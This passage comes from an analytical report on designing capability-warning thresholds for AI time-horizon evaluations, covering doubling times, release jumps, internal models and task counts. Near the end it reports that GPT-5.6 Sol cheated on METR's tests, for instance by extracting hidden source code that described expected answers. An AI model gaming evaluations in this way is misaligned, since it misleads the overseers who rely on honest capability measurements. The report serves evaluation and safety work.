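The lower rungs in the middle column are too close together to be useful. In January, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. A test that imprecise can't show whether a system has passed 8.2 hours but not 11. D/T is therefore only the minimum spacing. When progress is slow or tests are frequent, the rungs have to be farther apart to allow for measurement error.

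Safeguards can arrive late if the evaluator assumes too long a doubling time. If the evaluator assumes 7 months but the real figure is 3.6, a system gets from 11 hours to 40 in 6.7 months. That is still longer than the six months needed for testing and response, but the mistake has used up almost all of the allowance for error. A measured horizon just 12% too low would use up the rest. If the real doubling time is 89 days, the system gets there in 5.4 months, and the safeguards arrive two and a half weeks late even if the horizon was measured perfectly.

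These rungs are an illustration, because leading systems have already passed them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The example still shows one advantage of a wide gap. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it could have reliably placed a system at the warning rung but not at the danger.

### What a wider gap costs

A wider gap between rungs brings an earlier alarm. At 3.6 months per doubling, a system takes 9.6 months to get from 6.3-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks. If the evaluator detects the 6.3-hour level immediately and the response takes three months, the developer has safeguards in place more than six months before it needs them. During that time, it pays for extra security and perhaps withholds a useful product. If each doubling turns out to take 7 months, the same increase takes 19 months. Managers who have spent over a year preparing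 for a danger that hasn't arrived may be reluctant to act on the next alarm.

A slow response can make the gap too wide to be useful. If the developer needs a year to secure its models, the last gap grows to 5.2 doublings and the warning rung falls to 1.1 hours. METR's January figures put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, at about that level. Few developers would begin an expensive security programme because a system had completed a programming task that takes a person an hour, when the task they fear takes a full working week. Such a developer should do the slow parts of the response before any warning, so that R covers only the quick parts.

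Testing more often also narrows the gap. Taking one month off either D or R narrows it by 0.28 doublings when the doubling time is 3.6 months. Testing more often is usually cheaper than securing a company faster, but even continuous testing leaves the R/T part of the gap.

Wider spacing between the lower rungs means longer periods in which no system passes one. If the rungs are two doublings apart, the best system takes 7.2 months to get from one to the next at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one. With quarterly tests, several rounds in a row could pass without an alarm, and someone who saw only the alarms might think progress had stopped. The evaluator can prevent this by publishing the estimated horizon after every round, because the estimate rises even when no system reaches a new rung.

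### Which doubling time to use

METR alone has published doubling times from three to seven months. Much of the difference comes from which years are included, and some comes from the choice of tasks.

Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of about seven months covers 2019 to 2025. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and compared the old trend with the new one.

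| Models included | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed because both trends use the same horizons for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. In the other rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, though the models were mostly the same. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

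The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three. It comes from the shortest period, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. For models since 2023, the confidence interval was 107 to 161 days.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reportedly puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. Judging by the title, METR was finding the strongest models increasingly hard to test when it made this estimate.

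Another check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch puts the pace of leading models at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The check isn't independent, because the five-point rule comes from the models METR measured, but it would have revealed a large divergence between the two trends.

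*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Its author thought much of this speed came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The author expected the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding this training so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. The index scores and METR's reported November figure show no such slowdown so far, though one could still come in 2027.

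### Four curves through the same points

Using a single doubling time also means assuming that progress is exponential. Moss reanalysed METR's data using four possible paths for AI ability. One was steady exponential growth of the horizon, two allowed growth to accelerate, and one levelled off. All four fit the existing results about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts.

| Path | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years | Average doubling time in between |
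|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | 4.4 months |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 | 2.4 months |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 | 2.7 months |

The last column is calculated from the two dates, since 125 years is one month doubled 10.6 times. The path that levels off almost never reaches either length.

A METR researcher replied that the measurements go back to 2019, and that the exponential curve and a slightly accelerating one would probably fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models, refitted the curves, and still found that they fit about equally well. All four smooth curves fit poorly around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the data visibly bends.

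The choice of path matters much less for the next rung than for the whole ladder. Over the next six months, the exponential path and the gently accelerating quadratic path give similar growth. By the end of the decade, rungs six months apart would differ by a factor of 2.6 on the exponential path and 5.8 on the quadratic one. An evaluator who fixes all the spacings now is therefore relying on one long-range forecast. It is safer to use the current doubling time for the next gap only, and to estimate it again after each round.

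Naam disputes the measured trend itself. He argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate the length of task AI can complete in real work, and that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Growth looks faster in other OpenAI figures. iXBT reports that the company's agents completed 23% of 2–4 hour tasks in March and 35% of 4–8 hour tasks in the latest figures. Their success rate is now higher on tasks twice as long, so their horizon has more than doubled in roughly seven months.

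Both comparisons depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed as the models improved. The doubling time used to space rungs should therefore come from the same kind of task as the rungs themselves. METR's figure is suitable for well-defined software tasks with automatic scoring, but it may be wrong for a ladder of messier work, even if the human times are the same.

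### The UK institute's estimate for hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a ladder of hacking tasks, which is much closer to a specific danger. It first estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models had risen above even the faster trend.

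An evaluator who spaced a hacking ladder by the first estimate, with three months between tests and three months to respond, would have made the last gap 0.75 doublings, excluding allowances. If the doubling time was actually 4.7 months, a system would cross that gap in three and a half months. In the worst case, the evaluator would take three months to discover that the system had entered the gap, leaving the developer about two weeks for a response that needs three months.

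Such a revision can reflect an earlier underestimate, a real acceleration or both. The evaluator can't wait to find out which, because that takes several more model releases. An allowance of one doubling would have covered this revision but left less than half a doubling for errors in measuring the systems.

Other estimates for hacking have not all moved in the same direction. For the period since 2019, the later Lyptus study gave a longer doubling time than Peters's first one. But assuming too short a doubling time does less harm than assuming one that is too long. Someone who thinks 3.6 months is the best estimate, but uses 89 days to be safe, widens the last gap by 0.4 doublings. If 3.6 months is right, the alarm comes only six weeks early. It therefore makes sense to use the shortest well-supported doubling time for the last gap. The lower rungs can use the best estimate, since an error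 there does less harm.

### Jumps between releases

The trend line rises smoothly, but the best public horizon stays level for weeks or months and then jumps, because developers release models one at a time. The evaluator adds the allowance J for releases that land above the trend line. If every release landed exactly on the line, the flat periods and jumps would average out, and the evaluator would not need J.

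Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have been a larger jump than expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes that it came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five. Before its release, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, a little over two doublings above Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, more than half of that growth came with Anthropic's first release of the year.

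METR corrected its calculations in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its January figure of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 therefore isn't quite comparable with 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses the corrected data, gives 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. The increase from 4.9 to 12 hours is 1.3 doublings, about 0.6 more than the 0.7 that a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict for the time between the two releases.

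Part of the excess may be noise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that on the chart of 80% horizons, Opus 4.6 is close to a straight line through earlier OpenAI models.

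Errors in the human times may also have inflated the jump. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests, with great uncertainty, that correcting for them could lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, or half a doubling. If the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by that much but left Opus 4.5's unchanged, the jump would shrink to 0.8 doublings, which is nearly on trend.

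The size of the jump also depends on which companies' models the evaluator tests. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous best model from any company, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 0.4 doublings above the trend. An institute that tests every company's models can use this smaller figure, but a developer that tests only its own should use the larger one.

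An allowance of about half a doubling would roughly cover either version of this jump. In the 40-hour example, it would lower the warning rung from 6.3 hours to 4.5. But one release is weak evidence for the size of the next jump, so the evaluator should look at how far every leading model was from the trend. Some of those distances are measurement errors, so adding the largest one to a full allowance for error would count the same uncertainty twice.

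No allowance helps if one release takes a model past the warning rung and the danger, and the developer tests it only after release. The developer has to test the model during training or before release, while it can still delay the release. Even then, the developer may need R months before it can release the model safely.

### Models the public hasn't seen

The best public model may be well behind the best model inside a company. This gap doesn't matter for some threats, because criminals can't use a model its developer keeps private unless they steal it. If the danger is theft or the automation of AI research, the relevant horizon is the strongest internal model's.

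METR had an unusually close look at such models at Anthropic, where four of its researchers worked for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

The researchers measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7 times. Three internal models that finished training between July and October contributed heavily to the 1.9 figure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes them as better than any model the public has seen. The newsletter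 writer thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview.

If the horizon sped up by the same factor, Moss's doubling time would fall from 4.3 months to about 2.3. The last gap, which allows three months for testing and three for response, would widen from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 6.3. That factor would be 4.3 at one end of METR's confidence interval and 15 at the other.

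This is probably too pessimistic for the industry as a whole. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and a company that is catching up moves faster than the frontier. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year would be only a 1.2-fold speed-up over Epoch's 14. Applying Anthropic's acceleration to METR's newest doubling time would also count some progress twice, because that trend already reflects models from 2026.

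According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

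How long the acceleration lasts depends on its cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, better models shorten the doubling time, which produces better models sooner, and any fixed spacing between rungs becomes too narrow. If the economists are right, the pace depends more on how long companies can keep increasing their spending.

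Outsiders can't settle this dispute with the published evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this frustrated critics who already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. An evaluator outside Anthropic should therefore treat 1.9 as a warning that public trends can lag behind, rather than as a number to put into the formula.

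The internal lead is easier to include. The first of the three models finished training in July and was still unreleased when the study appeared, so public tests were at least three months behind. An evaluator who can test only public models but worries about internal ones should add that lead to D and R. At 3.6 months per doubling, three extra months widen the last gap by 0.8 doublings, which lowers the warning rung for a 40-hour danger from 6.3 hours to 3.5.

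The study also shows how long an assessment can take. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one year. By the end of October, METR's best estimate was close to that point. At 3.6 months per doubling, an 11-week assessment lasts 0.7 doublings, before any response begins.

### Testing by the calendar or by capability

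A developer can test on fixed dates or whenever its models have improved by a certain amount. Fixed dates are easier to promise and easier for outsiders to check. They also catch improvements that come without a new model, such as better software for running the old one. METR moved towards fixed dates in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which described plans for periodic assessments of each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

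When tests are held on fixed dates, the system improves more between them if progress speeds up. A capability trigger instead schedules each test after a set amount of improvement, however long that takes. Suppose the developer runs a quick test continually and begins the full assessment each time the horizon seems to have risen by half a doubling. The last gap is then 0.5 + R/T doublings, so an error in the doubling time T affects only the term for the response period R.

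| Doubling time | Gap with tests every 3 months | Gap with tests every half-doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.9 doublings | 0.9 doublings |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 doublings | 1.3 doublings |
| 2.3 months | 2.6 doublings | 1.8 doublings |

The two schedules need almost the same gap when progress is slow. At a doubling time of 2.3 months, the triggered schedule needs a gap 0.8 doublings smaller, but the developer has to run a full assessment about every five weeks.

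A general index could serve as the cheap test that triggers an assessment. By Naam's rule, half a doubling is about 2.5 points on the index, so if scores rise 14 points a year, the developer would run an assessment roughly every two months. The rule comes from software tasks, though, and a model can improve faster at hacking than its general score suggests. A small set of tasks on the dangerous subject itself would be a safer trigger. The developer also has to apply the trigger to models in training, or a large jump could go unnoticed until release.

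Many outside tests follow model releases, which come at irregular intervals and bring unequal gains in ability. METR warns on its measurements page that it may publish a model's horizon some time after release or skip the model. If a ladder relies on those measurements, nobody controls the time between assessments.

A test can also run on time and give no usable result. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. If a quarterly round fails in this way, the next reading comes six months after the last good one, so the final gap should have been 2.5 doublings instead of 1.7.

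The most robust schedule combines both methods by running a full assessment after every half-doubling on the cheap test, and at least every three months. The three-month limit reduces the damage if the cheap test misses an improvement, and the half-doubling trigger reduces it if progress speeds up. For the last gap, the evaluator should still assume that one round will fail, unless the developer agrees to withhold the model until someone has repeated the test.

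## Working out how many tasks each rung needs

Rungs spaced to match the speed of AI progress can still be too close together to distinguish in a test. With tests every three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the spacing rule allows rungs less than one doubling apart. At that spacing, a system's success rates on neighbouring rungs are so similar that chance can easily make the harder rung look easier.

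### From two horizons to a slope

An evaluator can calculate how fast success falls as tasks get longer from any two time horizons of the same system. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Mordi, writing for the website AIgazine, gives the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes.

The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings longer. Over that range, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so their natural logarithm falls from 1.39 to 0. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope of 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third.

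| Human time | Doublings above the 50% horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 49 min | 0 | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 1 | 40% |
| 19 h 16 min | 2 | 31% |
| 38 h 32 min | 3 | 23% |

METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the last row extends the curve beyond the data.

Other estimates of the slope are steeper. The error that METR corrected in March had made every curve slightly too shallow. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's data with a somewhat different method. For Opus 4.5, the results imply a slope of 0.69 and a 50% horizon of only 2.2 hours on the original suite, and a slope of 0.55 on the newer suite. For the stronger Opus 4.6, however, the slope on the newer suite is 0.42, so more than one model has a curve this shallow.

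### Telling two rungs apart

Suppose an evaluator puts one rung at Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and the next one doubling higher, then runs the model once on every task. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does. Statisticians call this second figure the *power* of the test. If the true success rates on the two rungs are p₁ and p₂, each rung needs about n tasks:

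n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With success rates of 50% and 40%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 tasks on each rung. If the rungs are three doublings apart, the rates are 50% and 23%, and 46 tasks on each rung are enough.

Few evaluators could build the larger ladder. Getting two successful timings for each of 385 eight-hour tasks would take 6,160 hours of skilled work. At the $50–$100 an hour that Witkin says METR paid, one rung would cost $308,000 to $616,000, before bonuses or failed attempts. Timing 46 tasks the same way would cost $37,000 to $74,000.

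With only 20 tasks on each rung and task length doubling from one rung to the next, the test would detect the difference less than 10% of the time. In about three tests out of ten, the model would solve at least as many tasks on the harder rung as on the easier one. Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.5 on the original suite, where it reportedly solved about a quarter of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours.

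The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, that their human times are right and that the lower rung is at the system's 50% horizon. Rungs far from the horizon are harder to separate. At three and four doublings above it, the success rates are 23% and 17%, and each rung needs about 610 tasks. A steeper slope greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. With a slope of 0.69 and the lower rung at the horizon, rungs one doubling apart need about 135 tasks each, and rungs three doublings apart need 19.

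### Fitting one curve to all the rungs

Fitting a success curve to the whole ladder uses the results from every rung, whereas comparing two rungs ignores the rest. A failure on a 40-hour task and a success on a 30-minute task both help to estimate the curve's slope.

This example uses seven rungs, each with tasks twice as long as the last, and places the system's 50% horizon at the middle rung. If the slope is 0.41, nine tasks per rung, or 63 in total, give an 80% chance of showing that success falls as tasks get longer. Showing a difference in success between just two neighbouring rungs would take 770 tasks. With 16 tasks per rung, the evaluator can estimate the horizon to within a factor of two in either direction, with 95% confidence.

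Fitting a curve lets the evaluator use fewer tasks by assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. If two rungs are equally hard for AI, as 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly are in METR's suite, the curve will still show the longer tasks as harder. The evaluator therefore has to check the curve's shape against the results before relying on it.

METR has 228 tasks, twice as many as in this example, but its confidence intervals are often about as wide or wider. Many of its tasks are far too short to help much in estimating a strong system's horizon, and many are similar to one another.

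### Why repeated attempts help so little

Running a system several times on the same task is much cheaper than building a new task. METR runs each new model six times on each task. But most of the extra attempts repeat the first result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of attempts in METR's data, every attempt had the same result.

Repeat attempts add little near GPT-5's horizon, where only about a third of the tasks had mixed outcomes. For rungs one doubling apart, six attempts per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 385 to 278 if GPT-5 had an even chance on each mixed task. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 257, because the tasks on one rung might still happen to suit GPT-5.

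The pattern appears even stronger in Zhao's fit for Opus 4.5 on the newer suite. On tasks at the model's 50% horizon, two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would both succeed 25% of the time. The fitted figure is about 45%, close to the 50% expected if the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the others.

Tasks in the same family also tend to have the same outcome, and a family in METR's suite can have up to 20 tasks. A model that can repair one faulty web server can probably repair a second, so the second task gives less evidence of its general ability than a task from another subject would.

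Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of tasks. If a family has k tasks and the correlation between their results is r, they count as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) unrelated tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, ten tasks from one family count as 2.7 unrelated tasks. An evaluator who needs 46 unrelated tasks would need about 100 tasks if they came in families of five with the same correlation.

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 related tasks has the same total weight as four single tasks. This stops large families from dominating the result, but related tasks still provide less information than unrelated ones. An evaluator with money for ten more tasks should usually write ten unrelated ones.

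### The interval of 5 to 66 hours

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a wide interval because the suite had too few hard tasks. If a danger began at 40 hours, as in the earlier example, METR could not have ruled out that the model had already passed that point. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly warned about how noisy the measurement was.

METR calculates such intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws task families at random from its suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to each random selection and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

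Opus 4.6 failed few of the long tasks. If a selection happens to leave out most of those failures, the curve falls more slowly and may not cross 50% until far beyond the longest task. This would explain why the interval extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.3 below it. The interval's upper end is more than twice as long as METR's longest task.

On the seven-rung ladder, an evaluator needs 16 tasks per rung to locate a horizon at the middle rung, but 50 per rung to locate one equally well at the top rung, where no task is longer than the horizon. A few tasks that nearly every system fails are therefore worth adding, even though they look useless at first.

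A handful of tasks also changed the estimate itself. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%.

One possible explanation was that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at problems that involve improving a program's performance. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect a horizon.

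Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed from 1.8 to 20.4 hours (3.5 doublings) to 2.8 to 12.2 hours (2.1 doublings). The gain was short-lived because later models soon exceeded the range of the suite.

### Setting the pass mark

The evaluator also has to decide how many tasks a system must solve to pass a rung. If the pass mark is 50% and the test is short, many systems that have reached the rung will fail, even if the rung stands for a 50% horizon. The next table gives the chance of passing a rung of 20 unrelated tasks, with one attempt at each and a slope of 0.41.

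| System's true 50% horizon | Passes if it must solve 10 of 20 | Passes if it must solve 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling below the rung | 24% | 58% |
| At the rung | 59% | 87% |
| One doubling above the rung | 87% | 98% |

With a pass mark of 10, the test misses a system exactly at the rung 41% of the time. Lowering the mark to 8 reduces that to 13%, but the test then also flags more than half of the systems one doubling below the rung.

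For a warning rung, the lower mark is usually the better choice, because a missed alarm does more harm than one that comes a doubling early. If false alarms also do a lot of harm, the only remedy is to add more tasks.

The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing any results. On a 20-task rung, a score of 9 is close enough to either mark that a developer could easily justify whichever one suits it.

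### Whether to use 50% or 80%

It is harder to decide whether the rung should require a success rate of about 50% or a higher one. The choice depends partly on whether an attacker can retry safely, but higher rates are also harder to measure.

For Opus 4.5, distinguishing a rung at the 80% horizon from one with tasks twice as long would take about 530 tasks per rung, compared with 385 at the 50% horizon. The success curve is flatter at the 80% horizon, so doubling task length lowers success only from 80% to 73%.

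The 80% horizon is also more easily distorted by failures at very easy tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need 299 tasks of that length, and the system would have to pass all of them.

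The choice of success rate can also change which model triggers a warning first. When METR measured Opus 4.5 in 2025, its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published. At 80%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly ahead, at 32 minutes to Opus 4.5's 27, according to Mordi. The confidence intervals are too wide for either lead to mean much.

Neither percentage measures how consistently a model solves a given task. A model with an 80% success rate on a rung may solve four fifths of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. For an attacker whose task is in the first group, that model is completely reliable. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that measures consistency more directly, by finding the task length, in human time, at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

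For most ladders, it is better to place rungs by the 50% horizon because it takes fewer tasks to measure. If the danger requires a reliable system, the evaluator can use the curve to estimate how far the system is from the required success rate, then test it repeatedly on a few tasks as similar as possible to the dangerous one.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate that distance in 2025. He suggested that an AI agent has the same *hazard* throughout a task, meaning the same chance of going fatally wrong in each further minute of human time, provided it hasn't already done so. Success would then decline like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

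p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of the four-hour tasks. Under this model, every system's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon. Ord found that the model explained METR's early results well.

The model does not fit Opus 4.5's horizons. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured one is 27 minutes, only 9% of the 50% horizon. The model would also make the ladder look much easier to build. Success would fall from 50% to 25% over one doubling, so rungs spaced one doubling apart would need 55 tasks each.

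The bigger danger is that an evaluator will misjudge tasks above the horizon. On 19-hour tasks, two doublings above it, Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 6% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 31%. An evaluator who relied on Ord's constant-hazard model could dismiss a threat that, by METR's curve, the system can already carry out in nearly a third of attempts.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis and concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Fergus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall, and found that it fell for both people and AI. For leading models, the shapes he reported put the 80% horizon at 15% to 28% of the 50% horizon.

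Zhao showed in November that a success curve alone cannot establish this, because a mixture of different tasks can produce the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half.

| Human time | Success on the first kind | Success on the second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
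| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The hazard is constant within each task, but the average success rate falls more and more slowly than a single half-life would predict, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the second kind. The 80% horizon of the mixture is 22% of its 50% horizon, well below Ord's 32%.

Zhao proves a more general result for the kind of curve METR uses. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the hazard within each task could be rising, constant or falling. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which.

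Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks suggests that the hazard rises for the five strongest models on the original suite, as one would expect if mistakes build up. This relies on several assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. On the newer suite, the result depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Zhao adds that even a clear rise might only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time.

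The evaluator can place rungs using only the success curve, without knowing what causes its shape. The cause matters for predicting what would happen if an attacker split a long task into parts or corrected the system halfway. Zhao suggests testing systems repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite doesn't allow.

### Choosing a spacing

The number of tasks an evaluator can include also limits how close together the rungs can be, often more than AI progress does. The counts below assume unrelated tasks, one attempt at each, and a lower rung at the system's 50% horizon. The first slope comes from Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's original suite and the second from Zhao's fit on the newer one.

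| Rung spacing | Tasks per rung, slope 0.41 | Tasks per rung, slope 0.55 | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 385 | 207 | With a few dozen tasks per rung, a fitted curve can locate the horizon, but a difference between two neighbouring rungs may be chance |
| 2 doublings | 99 | 54 | The upper rung is harder, if the evaluator can afford about 110 to 200 tasks for the two rungs |
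| 3 doublings | 46 | 26 | The upper rung is harder, and a specialised team could build enough tasks to show it |
| 4 doublings | 28 | 17 | The upper rung is clearly harder, but at 3.6 months per doubling the best systems take over 14 months to reach it from the rung below |

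## Adding rungs longer than anyone has timed

A ladder stops giving useful warnings once the best systems can do the tasks on its top rung. The evaluator then knows a system is above the top, but not by how much. Longer tasks would help, but they are the hardest to time people on. METR reached this point in the spring of 2026.

### The top of METR's suite

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took contractors 8 hours or less. The January suite has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than in the original suite, and the other 26 have estimated times. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

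Five tasks are too few to measure a strong system. If a system solved three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be from 15% to 95%.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the top of the test suite's range in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably.

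When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it gave the 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours". That figure is of little use to an evaluator worried about a danger that arises at a 40-hour horizon, because the model could be 1.3 doublings below that level or well past it.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Mythos Preview had exhausted the suite only at a 50% success rate. He argued that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% and more at 95%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

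Marcus is right that a stricter success rate keeps a suite useful for longer, but not for very long. An 80% horizon of 4 hours is two doublings below 16 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 4 hours in April would have reached 16 hours by about November. A stricter rate is also the wrong measure if an attacker needs only one success and can retry safely.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

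Longer tasks don't help if evaluators can't tell which successes are real. METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the unusually high rate of cheating, gave 50% horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gives the lowest horizon, and counting passes obtained by cheating as successes gives the highest. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a value in between. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which eight succeed honestly, six fail and six pass by cheating. With the slope of 0.41 from the earlier example, the three rules give the following horizons.

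| Rule for the cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 8 of 14 (57%) | 26 hours |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 67 hours |

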